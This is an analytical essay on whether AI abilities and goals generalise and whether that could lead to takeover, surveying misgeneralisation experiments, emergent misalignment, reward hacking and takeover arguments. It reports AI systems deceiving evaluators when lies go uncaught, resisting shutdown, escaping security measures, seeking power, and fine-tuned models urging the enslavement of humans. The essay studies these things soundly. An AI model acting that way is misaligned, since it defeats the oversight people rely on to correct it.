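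Recent models still have trouble with these decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it. The test is small, and the researchers' own company published it, but the results are consistent with the rejected research projects described earlier.

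Other evidence suggests that AI can help more than it did in the trial. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help.

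*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly, because some studies measure written answers and others measure laboratory work. It also notes that organised groups can pool skills and equipment that a lone person lacks. The trial by Hong and colleagues therefore provides little evidence about what a system could achieve with a team of trained biologists.

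### Forecasts that missed in both directions

In a survey linked to the trial, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. They predicted that 27% of the group with AI help would complete the central tasks, compared with 12% of the other group. Both predictions were too high, and the expected gap did not appear.

In computer security, progress was faster than past trends suggested. AISI estimates the length of security task that a model can complete 80% of the time, much as METR does for software. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which means a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

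AISI does not present these trends as predictions, and it does not know whether the two models were an exception or part of a faster trend. Its tests can no longer distinguish well between the two possibilities, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

### Emergence and the choice of score

A trend is hardest to extend when earlier models score almost nothing. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases of abilities that smaller models lacked but larger ones had. Researchers call this *emergence*, and they also use the term for abilities that appear partway through training. *Emergence* (2025) reports that in some of these cases, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then did much better. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025)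 quotes Wei and colleagues' conclusion that researchers could not predict such abilities simply by extending the results of smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), tracing many of the jumps to how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If only completely correct answers count, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

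| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A model with 50% accuracy on each step would probably get no complete answers on a test of 100 multi-step questions, so it would appear to lack the ability. A larger model with 99% accuracy on each step would appear to have gained it suddenly. Someone who scored the steps separately could have measured steady improvement between the two.

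AISI's tests on a simulated network provide a real example. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and finished the whole attack in none of its ten attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten. The change looks gradual when measured by average steps, but looks like a new ability when measured by complete attacks.

Schaeffer and his co-authors are right that a sudden rise in a score need not mean a sudden change inside the model. But for many dangerous abilities, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, because an attacker who stops at step 22 of 32 has not taken over the network. Such scores are also very sensitive to small improvements at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model would need about 96.3% accuracy per step to finish 30% of attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%.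 A forecaster who misjudged per-step accuracy by two percentage points could therefore misjudge the success rate of whole attacks by a factor of two.

Measuring partial progress also requires knowing the steps. That is possible for a network attack that AISI designed, but harder for an ability nobody has studied yet.

### Abilities that arrive at random times

Some abilities appear abruptly even when the scoring gives partial credit. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten copies of each size, each trained from different random starting parameters and saved at many stages of training.

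One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten copies of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some copies of the smaller models never did. Copies learned it at different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The team marked answers right or wrong and also tracked the probability that a model gave to the right number. That probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, so right-or-wrong scoring can't explain the jump.

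The model's attention heads changed at the same time. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another found the part to copy, much like the pair of heads that completes "Michael Jordan". The model needed both heads, which may help explain why the ability appeared all at once.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took a saved version of the model from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those the same heads had after the jump, leaving everything else unchanged. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could, so it had mainly lacked those attention patterns.

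The researchers then trained small models on artificial data, where they knew the correct pattern. In one task, the model had to predict the next row of cells in a grid, and each new cell depended only on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The rule had the same form however long the rows were, but models took much longer to learn it as the rows grew. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right three cells, it learned the rule almost immediately.

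A model can therefore show no progress on a task during training even when it lacks only one pattern it needs to succeed. Baherwani and colleagues tested simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether the same is true of more sophisticated abilities in larger models. The ability to write exploits probably depends on many skills, so it could appear more gradually.

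### Forecasting with hints

Researchers can sometimes get useful information from models that fail a test completely by making the test easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, do this by giving models part of a worked solution. In its simplest form, their formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of the amount of computing used in training, H is the amount of help, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The researchers fit the three β values to the results of small models with different amounts of help, then set H to zero and C to the size of the model they want to predict. If β₂ were three times β₁, raising H from 0 to 1 would have the same effect as using a thousand times as much computing. The full version also allows for scores that level off at the top or bottom.

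Without hints, models in one family scored close to zero on school mathematics problems until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. When the prompt included the solution with half its words hidden, models trained with less than a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%. In another experiment, a stronger model that had the solution influenced each word of the answer. The researchers used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation, and their prediction was within 3 percentage points. The usual method, which uses only scores without hints, gave a prediction 13 points too low.

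Hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several model families and three sets of problems. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes related approaches. One is to train small models further on a task so that the ability appears at a smaller size. Another is to look for the prediction loss at which an ability appears, since loss can be a better guide than the number of parameters.

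Such results weaken the claim that nobody can foresee emergent abilities. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and exam questions. They expect it to extend to long tasks such as attacking a network, but did not test these. Their hints also require either problems with known solutions or a stronger model, which a developer could prepare for a danger it already had in mind.

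### What smooth averages leave unpredictable

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, even if individual abilities appear suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues' findings support one explanation, that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly and at a different time. No single skill affects the average much, as the earlier example of learning addition showed.

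An average over many models can also hide large differences between them. If seven of ten copies learn a task perfectly and three don't learn it at all, their average accuracy is 70%, but no copy has an accuracy near 70%. Someone could predict that average without knowing which copies will learn the task. That is a problem for a company that trains one very large model, because it needs to know whether that particular model will have a particular ability.

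Repeated testing during training can catch some of these changes, but only if somebody has thought to test for the ability and the test is hard enough. Mythos Preview nearly reached the top of Anthropic's existing security tests, so the company's researchers turned to having it search real software for unknown flaws. Even a good test's results can go out of date quickly. In AISI's first results, Mythos Preview had not completed the Cooling Tower test, but about a month later a newer version of the same model had completed it three times.

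## Do intended goals carry over when abilities do?

A model that can break into software contributes to an AI takeover only if it would use that ability against people's wishes, which depends on its goals. Developers use training to shape goals as well as abilities. Researchers call a system *aligned* if it pursues what its developers intended. Some researchers expect alignment to fail in unfamiliar situations where abilities still work, because training determines abilities more reliably than goals.

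### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Suppose a company trains a model to judge whether programs are correct, using labels from an engineer who gets every one right. A model that reports whether the code is correct would get a perfect score, but so would a model that predicts what the engineer would say. Training scores only the answers, so it can't distinguish between the two models. They disagree only when a program has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, in which case the first model calls the program faulty and the second calls it correct.

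Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use this example and state the problem formally. Let U be the training objective, Ũ some other objective, and S the collection of conditions that training covers. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

best(U, σ) = best(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S

where σ is one set of conditions, and best(U, σ) is the set of all policies (rules for choosing actions) that score highest on U under those conditions. The objectives *substantially diverge* if there are also conditions under which every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U.

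Friedl and colleagues prove that if training is ambiguous between two substantially divergent objectives, it may produce a system that pursues the wrong one under new conditions. A system that always pursues the unintended objective Ũ can also do as well as possible on the intended objective U throughout training, so a method that accepts any optimal system would accept it. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

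The paper applies this to getting an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including those its developers cannot check. If the engineer's labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally will predict the engineer's labels instead of reporting its beliefs. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other programs, training may still produce a system that predicts the engineer's labels.

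The theorem proves only that this may happen. It covers training methods that don't favour any one of several equally successful systems. Real methods do favour some solutions over others, which could help or hurt. The theorem also covers only methods that evaluate a system by its behaviour, so a developer who could read a network's goals from its internal activity might avoid the problem. Ordinary testing helps less. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and therefore generalise differently. More tests help only if they include situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

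### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it from screen images. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and no reward for anything else. A program generated new levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few of them. But in every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

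The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. For an agent that survives, the rewards for the two possible goals are as follows:

| Goal | Coin at the right-hand end (training) | Coin in a random place (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Move right | 10 | 0, unless the coin is in the way |

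The reward was correct, since it always went to agents that reached the coin. But in the original training levels, agents could earn the same reward by seeking the coin or by only moving right. When just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for the coin far more often. An agent that only moved right would then lose at most 2% of its reward, averaging at least 9.8 instead of 10, but training can correct even a small loss if it recurs often enough.

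Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's substitute goal was to move right or to reach the wall. When they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the training method also produces a *critic*, a part of the system that estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

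The experiment shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers deliberately chose levels that would cause it. The coin still had some influence on the agents, which missed it less often than agents would have if it had been invisible. Better methods may reduce the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that was rewarded only in levels with the coin on the right. It kept learning in the altered levels without any further information about reward, and it generalised to pursuing the coin.

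### When a means becomes the goal

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, an agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It had learned to value keys, which were only a means to the reward.

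In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a failure that nobody had deliberately set up. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it trained alongside an expert that always visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it followed this partner and collected one penalty after another, even though the information it received included the penalties. An agent that did nothing would usually have scored about zero. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

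Training can leave a system's abilities ambiguous as well as its goals. For example, BERT learned shortcuts for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and these worked in training but failed elsewhere. Goals get separate attention because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to make things much worse, whereas a system whose abilities fail usually achieves less.

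The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning and in large models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6". Each example had two unknown letters, and the model had to ask for their values. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent both with asking only for needed values and with always asking at least one question.

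### Why trained models never quite satisfy their objective

Even without such ambiguity, Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no model trained under realistic conditions exactly satisfies its objective. They compare the trained model, f̂, with the best possible model, f*. L is each model's average loss over all the situations it will meet in use, and the gap between them has three parts:

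L(f̂) − L(f*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the inputs the model will receive. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function. None of these errors can be negative, and in practice none is zero, so some gap always remains.

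Estimation error matters most for goals because it changes which behavior training rewards. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage because its training photographs showed insects there. Similarly, in CoinRun's training levels, the goal "move right" worked as well as "reach the coin".

However, a system can fall short of an objective without pursuing a different one. A classifier that mislabels 1% of its photographs has failed to satisfy its objective, but it isn't working towards anything else. The same three errors also limit abilities. So Maier and colleagues need Goodhart's law to reach their conclusion about losing control. This is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it hard enough. They argue that strong optimisation can turn even a modest gap between the intended and actual goals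 into outright opposition, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation that takes. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. The argument from Goodhart's law is much less certain than the three errors, which are standard learning theory. Maier and colleagues claim only that the worst form of the law is plausibly the default.

### The sharp left turn

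CoinRun agents did not become any more capable when the coin moved. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, worries about a stage at which a system's abilities suddenly reach far beyond its training and its alignment does not. He calls this the sharp left turn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, an AI system will generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without training for its most impressive feats.
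2. Abilities spread this widely because accurate and useful thinking has a common structure, so many different tasks teach the same lessons.
3. Nothing similar pulls a system's goals towards the ones people intended, because the same abilities can serve almost any goal.
4. Greater ability also gives a system reasons to get around restrictions, such as letting people shut it down, that would interfere with its goal.
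5. Therefore, when abilities spread to new fields, alignment will by default fail to spread with them.

Soares imagines a company that trains a system in many simulated environments, where it follows instructions, accepts being switched off and answers moral questions well. In this scenario, the system's training against wishful thinking still works after the sharp left turn, because wishful thinking would make it less effective, but it no longer accepts being switched off, because that would prevent it from achieving anything.

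Abilities and goals differ mainly in how their errors come to light. In a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Yudkowsky says that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but nothing in the world contradicts a goal. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, gives an example of a wrong belief being corrected. Suppose faulty training data taught a model that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with 2. When the model uses such an answer to design a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, so it can trace the error and learn to ignore its first guess.

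Suppose faulty data taught a model to be nice and also to make people depend on it. The model might notice the second tendency, but that tendency doesn't make any calculation fail. Whether the model tries to change depends on what it already wants. It could correct itself if it wanted to have the values its trainers intended, but someone would first have to give it that desire.

This is a good reason to expect abilities to carry over more easily than intended goals, but a less convincing reason to expect the two to separate suddenly. Feedback is much slower in some fields than in software, so a system's abilities may spread unevenly and give people time to check its goals. Developers also correct goals throughout training, though they have to supply the corrections themselves.

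Another difficulty is that hardly any evidence from current systems could refute Soares's argument. He says he would learn little from a model's success with moral questions, because a model can know the right answer without caring about it. That is a fair point, but he also concedes that his doubters will probably keep doubting until it is too late, because he expects little new evidence before the sharp left turn. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that some milestones in ability might too, if systems passed them without such a turn.

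### Is human evolution a precedent?

Soares's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, so it gave our ancestors hunger and a desire for sex, which served that purpose well. People later became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, but they did not adopt it as their goal. They became able to land on the Moon, but their behaviour drifted away from what selection had favoured, as when they invented condoms.

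Quintin Pope, another writer on alignment, argued in 2023 that this happened for reasons that don't apply to AI. He estimates that if a brain makes two small adjustments a second, a person makes more than a billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution changes the genes only once in that time. When most animals die, everything they learned is lost. Human culture passes some of that learning on. Human abilities then grew rapidly because an enormous amount of learning that had gone to waste began to accumulate. AI developers don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the results and make one small change to the design, so they have no similar amount of wasted learning to start saving.

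Pope also denies that the human case shows goals failing to generalise, because each person learns from birth in their own surroundings. A prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker are therefore more like two separate training runs than one system trained in prehistoric conditions and then placed in modern ones.

Some writers dispute that evolution failed. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that people still want children and have not gone extinct.

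Pope's objection seriously weakens evolution as evidence that AI abilities will jump suddenly. It weakens the claim about goals less, because that claim is also supported by the CoinRun agents, which acquired the wrong goal through ordinary reinforcement learning. Pope accepts that AI could advance very quickly in other ways, for instance if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects alignment methods to keep working if that happens, because methods such as training on human feedback have kept working through many past improvements. He and Soares disagree about whether they would still work after a much larger change.

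### Is judging easier than doing?

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge reverses Soares's claim. He argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. He therefore expects a system's grasp of human values to extend further than its ability to act. As support, he points out that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it, and that reward models are often small additions to a language model that work well without much training effort. He adds that human writing is full of discussion about values, so a language model learns about them while learning to predict text. Finally, a system can assume that something is bad when it is unsure, but it has no equally simple rule for when it is unsure how to act.

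This is a strong argument that advanced systems will understand what people want, but a system can understand that without being motivated to act on it. The model that predicts the engineer's labels might detect that a program is faulty and still call it correct. Millidge accepts part of this objection. He writes that he doesn't completely understand how developers could instil values in the parts of a system that learn directly from reward, and he warns that a system might find and exploit weaknesses in the model that judges it.

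Some experiments on judging are also discouraging. In the weak-teacher experiments by Burns and colleagues, students gained much less when predicting which replies people prefer than on other language tasks. The critic in CoinRun, which was trained only to judge situations, misjudged them too. But it learned only from ambiguous levels, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of text about what people value. Millidge's argument therefore applies better to language models than to game-playing agents.

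### What Byrnes adds

Byrnes thinks both sides are partly right because they imagine systems with different amounts of independence. He argues that open-ended progress requires producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. People can do all three. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. When Byrnes wrote his review, he thought publicly available AI models could not do all three to any significant degree without people. He also thinks Pope explains how ideas spread but leaves out how people select and build on them.

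A system that could do all three would keep creating situations its training had never covered. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary designer, Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and made them like sweet food because it helped them survive. This worked as intended until people used their abilities to invent ice cream, which did not exist when Ev carefully tested her design.

One of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows the same effect on a small scale. An agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer remained. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so its training could not distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". The agent's own improvement then created a situation in which the two goals differed. Once skilled, it cut down every tree in most of its environments and earned almost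 nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave enough trees standing, but in versions where trees could not grow back once they had all gone, it could not recover.

The amount of supervision therefore matters a great deal. People can have preferences about things nobody knows how to do. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. If people can give an opinion whenever a system discovers a new option, their preferences can keep up with its abilities, as Millidge expects. If the system works alone for a long time, its original training has to cover options that nobody imagined, and Soares's worry becomes more serious.

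Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects developers to build systems that work without people. But he grants that developers have tools Ev lacked, including ways to inspect a system's internals and supervise it as it runs. One reader replied that language models also learn from millions of accounts of what people feel and value, a far more detailed guide than a few crude drives. This is a real difference from Ev's situation, but it again concerns a system's knowledge more than its goals.

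### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Researchers have tested how widely a change in a language model's behaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The examples contained nothing about politics, philosophy or violence.

The new model often behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. According to Nature Asia (2026), the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The researchers chose the questions, so the 20% is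 not an estimate for ordinary conversation.

To find out what caused the effect, the team trained other copies on different data:

| Further training | Broad misbehaviour on the same questions? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaws hidden from the user | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code for an educational purpose | No |
| Examples that make a model comply with harmful requests | No |

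The main experiment was repeated ten times and each of the others six times, so the difference was not a quirk of one training run.

In the most informative version, the educational one, the model still learned to write insecure code, but the examples gave a harmless reason for it, such as a class on computer security. This prevented the wider misbehaviour. A referee's report published with the later paper in *Nature*, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, likewise notes that the effect doesn't appear when users ask for insecure code. So the misbehaviour was caused by what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote the code, not by the code itself.

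This is another case of ambiguous training. Examples of code with hidden flaws fit both an assistant that writes bad code but is otherwise normal and one that doesn't mind harming people. Training could have produced the narrower change, but in many answers the model behaved like the more harmful assistant. When the user wants insecure code, the examples fit an ordinary helpful assistant just as well.

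Betley and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and also in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that they reported the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba. The *Nature* version of the research, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), says that the experiments explain some of the mechanisms but leave many aspects unresolved.

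In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a similar spread from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. This is more worrying for developers. Few would deliberately train a chatbot to hide security flaws, but a model can discover ways to exploit the scoring during ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone choosing harmful examples.

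Changing the stated reason for a behaviour is one way to limit the spread, as the educational examples show. Another is to adjust the model's internal activity. Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes *persona vectors*, internal patterns that correspond to traits such as maliciousness or sycophancy. Researchers find them by comparing a model's activity on examples with and without the trait, and can then turn the trait up or down. Filtering training data may be less reliable. Qureshi warns that when one model trains on another's output, unwanted traits could survive in subtle patterns after the visibly bad examples are gone.

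### Why both sides can claim these results

People who share Soares's concern see emergent misalignment as evidence that developers have little control over what a model learns from its data. A small change in one kind of task altered the model's behaviour in many others, though nothing in the examples specified this. The change also partly undid the earlier training that had made GPT-4o behave well.

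The same results support the optimists. Training a model on insecure code affected more than its code, which suggests that a model learns something like a character and applies it in very different situations. If so, good character should spread too. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions, although its developers probably hadn't trained it on each of them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes successes of this kind as somewhat reassuring. It compares AI systems with image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. A system's motives might likewise be strange and still lead to safe behaviour in most new situations.

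Such reliability may not be enough if a rare failure could be irreversible. The tree-chopping agent recovered from its mistake only in the versions where the trees could grow back. A classifier's mistake usually affects one photograph, but a single failure by a system with dangerous abilities might do permanent harm.

None of these experiments reproduces the sharp left turn. Soares predicts that intended goals will fail because abilities grow, but Betley and colleagues changed a model's training data without giving it a large new set of abilities. Testing Soares's prediction would require checking a system's goals before and after a large gain in ability, in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions.

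Alarming answers are also weak evidence about goals. A model that writes that AI should enslave humans may be playing a villain for one reply. To show that the model has this goal, researchers would have to find it pursuing the goal over many steps and despite obstacles.

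## Is general ability enough for a takeover?

To take over, a system with broad abilities and the wrong goals would still have to get past people who can watch it, restrict it and switch it off. Writers who expect a takeover therefore also argue that such a system will have reasons to deceive people and will be strong enough to defeat them. Their critics mostly accept that AI could become very capable, but doubt these claims.

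### Cotra's scenario

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research. Magma uses reinforcement learning on a wide range of difficult tasks, with people judging much of the work. The story has five steps:

1. Training makes Alex competent at many tasks and makes it behave safely, as far as its evaluators can tell.
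2. Alex gains a broad understanding of the world and can make creative plans for long-term goals.
3. Alex also learns that it is a machine-learning model, how Magma trains it and how its evaluators think. Cotra calls this *situational awareness*.
4. Evaluators make mistakes, so a deceptive answer sometimes earns more than an honest one. Training pushes Alex to appear safe at all times and to deceive people when that pays.
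5. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work. They change the world so fast that people lose track of what they are doing, and taking control becomes the best way for Alex to achieve almost any goal, including high reward.

General ability comes from steps 1 and 2, which Cotra assumes. The other three steps are what she thinks would probably follow.

To illustrate step 4, suppose an honest report earns 8 points, a false but more impressive one earns 10, and a false report that an evaluator catches loses 20. If evaluators catch a fraction q of false reports, lying earns 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q on average, which is more than 8 when q is below about 7%. Raising the penalty to 200 points lowers that threshold to about 1%. But training can only punish the lies that evaluators catch, so it may teach a model to lie only when nobody will notice. Cotra similarly argues that if Magma punished a failed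 attempt to seize control, Alex would probably become more patient.

Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if companies keep building stronger models without pausing, if this kind of training works at a large enough scale, and if companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She adopts the assumptions about pausing and precautions, without claiming they are true, to work out what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent one.

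Step 5 is the least certain. Even if training rewards deception in ordinary tasks, Alex has never practised taking control, and a habit of exaggerating in reports may not carry over to that. In the insecure-code experiments by Betley and colleagues, bad habits spread well beyond the training examples in some versions but not all.

### Could such training produce a scientist?

One machine-learning researcher, in an online discussion of the essay, put the chance that this training could produce a model like Alex at about zero. Automating research means automating every part of it, including having new ideas and judging which are good. Human feedback had worked in narrow settings, where tasks were short and feedback was frequent and accurate. A research project can take years and seldom produces a clear success, and people find it hard to judge the work along the way.

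Others replied that someone could have made the same argument about language models in 2017, before larger ones learned to do many things that had seemed out of reach. The critic answered that, by this reasoning, no field would ever need a breakthrough.

Later events give both sides some support. Training on answers that a program can check has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, so a probability near zero now looks overconfident. But agents did much less well in the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

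If models keep improving fastest in fields such as computer security, Cotra's story will be less accurate, but the world won't necessarily be safer.

### Planning for outcomes

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024) that very hard work requires a dangerous kind of planning. They have in mind projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

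1. Nobody knows the steps to a cure for cancer, so people can specify the task only by its outcome.
2. The obstacles will be new and varied, so a system can't succeed by following memorised strategies.
3. It must therefore be able to work out for itself which actions lead to the outcome.
4. It will also have to learn new facts and skills, so its abilities will change after training.
5. Training that judges only behaviour leaves many possible goals open, so the system will probably pursue one that nobody intended.
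6. A system this capable could probably escape realistic security measures.

They define a goal that depends purely on outcomes by a property that can be written as

P(success | S, a) = P(success | S)

where S is the future state of the world and a is the system's actions. Once someone knows the state, learning how the system brought it about tells them nothing more about whether it succeeded. If the patient is cured, it makes no difference whether the system asked for laboratory time or stole it. A rule such as "don't steal" breaks the equation, because it makes the action itself matter.

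Their first three steps are persuasive about what such a system could do, but less so about what it would tend to do. A good engineer can get around almost any obstacle to building a bridge and still refuse to bribe the inspector. A system might likewise pursue whatever outcome someone assigns it, within limits, and have no further goals once the project ends. Gillen and Barnett accept that such limits on behaviour are possible, so their case for catastrophe depends mainly on their claim about unintended goals. They are fairly confident in most of their individual claims, but think some sections probably contain mistakes, which could plausibly change their conclusions dramatically.

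The argument doesn't cover the pure imitators that Cohen and Hutter consider safe, though a company that wants new science will probably reward results.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to keep going when something gets in the way, so it comes to behave as if it wants things. They expect those wants to differ from what developers intended, as in Soares's argument about the sharp left turn.

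Besides general ability, the book's argument depends mainly on *superintelligence*, meaning a system that is better than people at nearly every kind of mental work. In its account, such a system would have its own uses for the energy and materials people need to live, and people could not stop it. Developers would also get only one chance, because a method that controls weaker systems might fail on the first one strong enough to take over.

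The book argues that people would lose, but doesn't claim to know how, just as anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. The chess prediction is reliable because both players start with the same pieces. With only a king and a pawn, the program would lose to an ordinary club player who had a full set. People start with the power stations, the factories, the armies and the off switches, so the chess comparison doesn't show that they would lose to an AI.

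A large enough advantage in ability could make up for that, because a system could earn what it lacked, steal it, or persuade people to provide it. If a system were better than all of humanity at nearly everything, general ability would almost be enough. The argument is much weaker for a system that is only somewhat better than people, or better at only some things.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

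| Premise | Probability | Running total | Is it about ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build systems that plan, understand their situation and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | Mostly |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | No |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still seem worth using | 40% | 20.8% | No |
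| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% | No |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Partly |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | No |

Carlsmith's total is about 5%. Setting the first premise to 100%, so that such systems are certain to be possible, raises it only to 7.9%. The fifth premise also depends partly on ability, specifically on how the systems compare with the people opposing them. Setting both premises to 100% raises the total to about 20%. So on his other numbers, a catastrophe is still unlikely even if ability is no obstacle.

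But the other probabilities should probably change too. If such systems arrive soon, developers have less time to learn to control them, which makes the third and fourth premises more likely. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

His first premise also doesn't require general ability. The systems only need to beat people at certain tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.

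### General ability without a general agent
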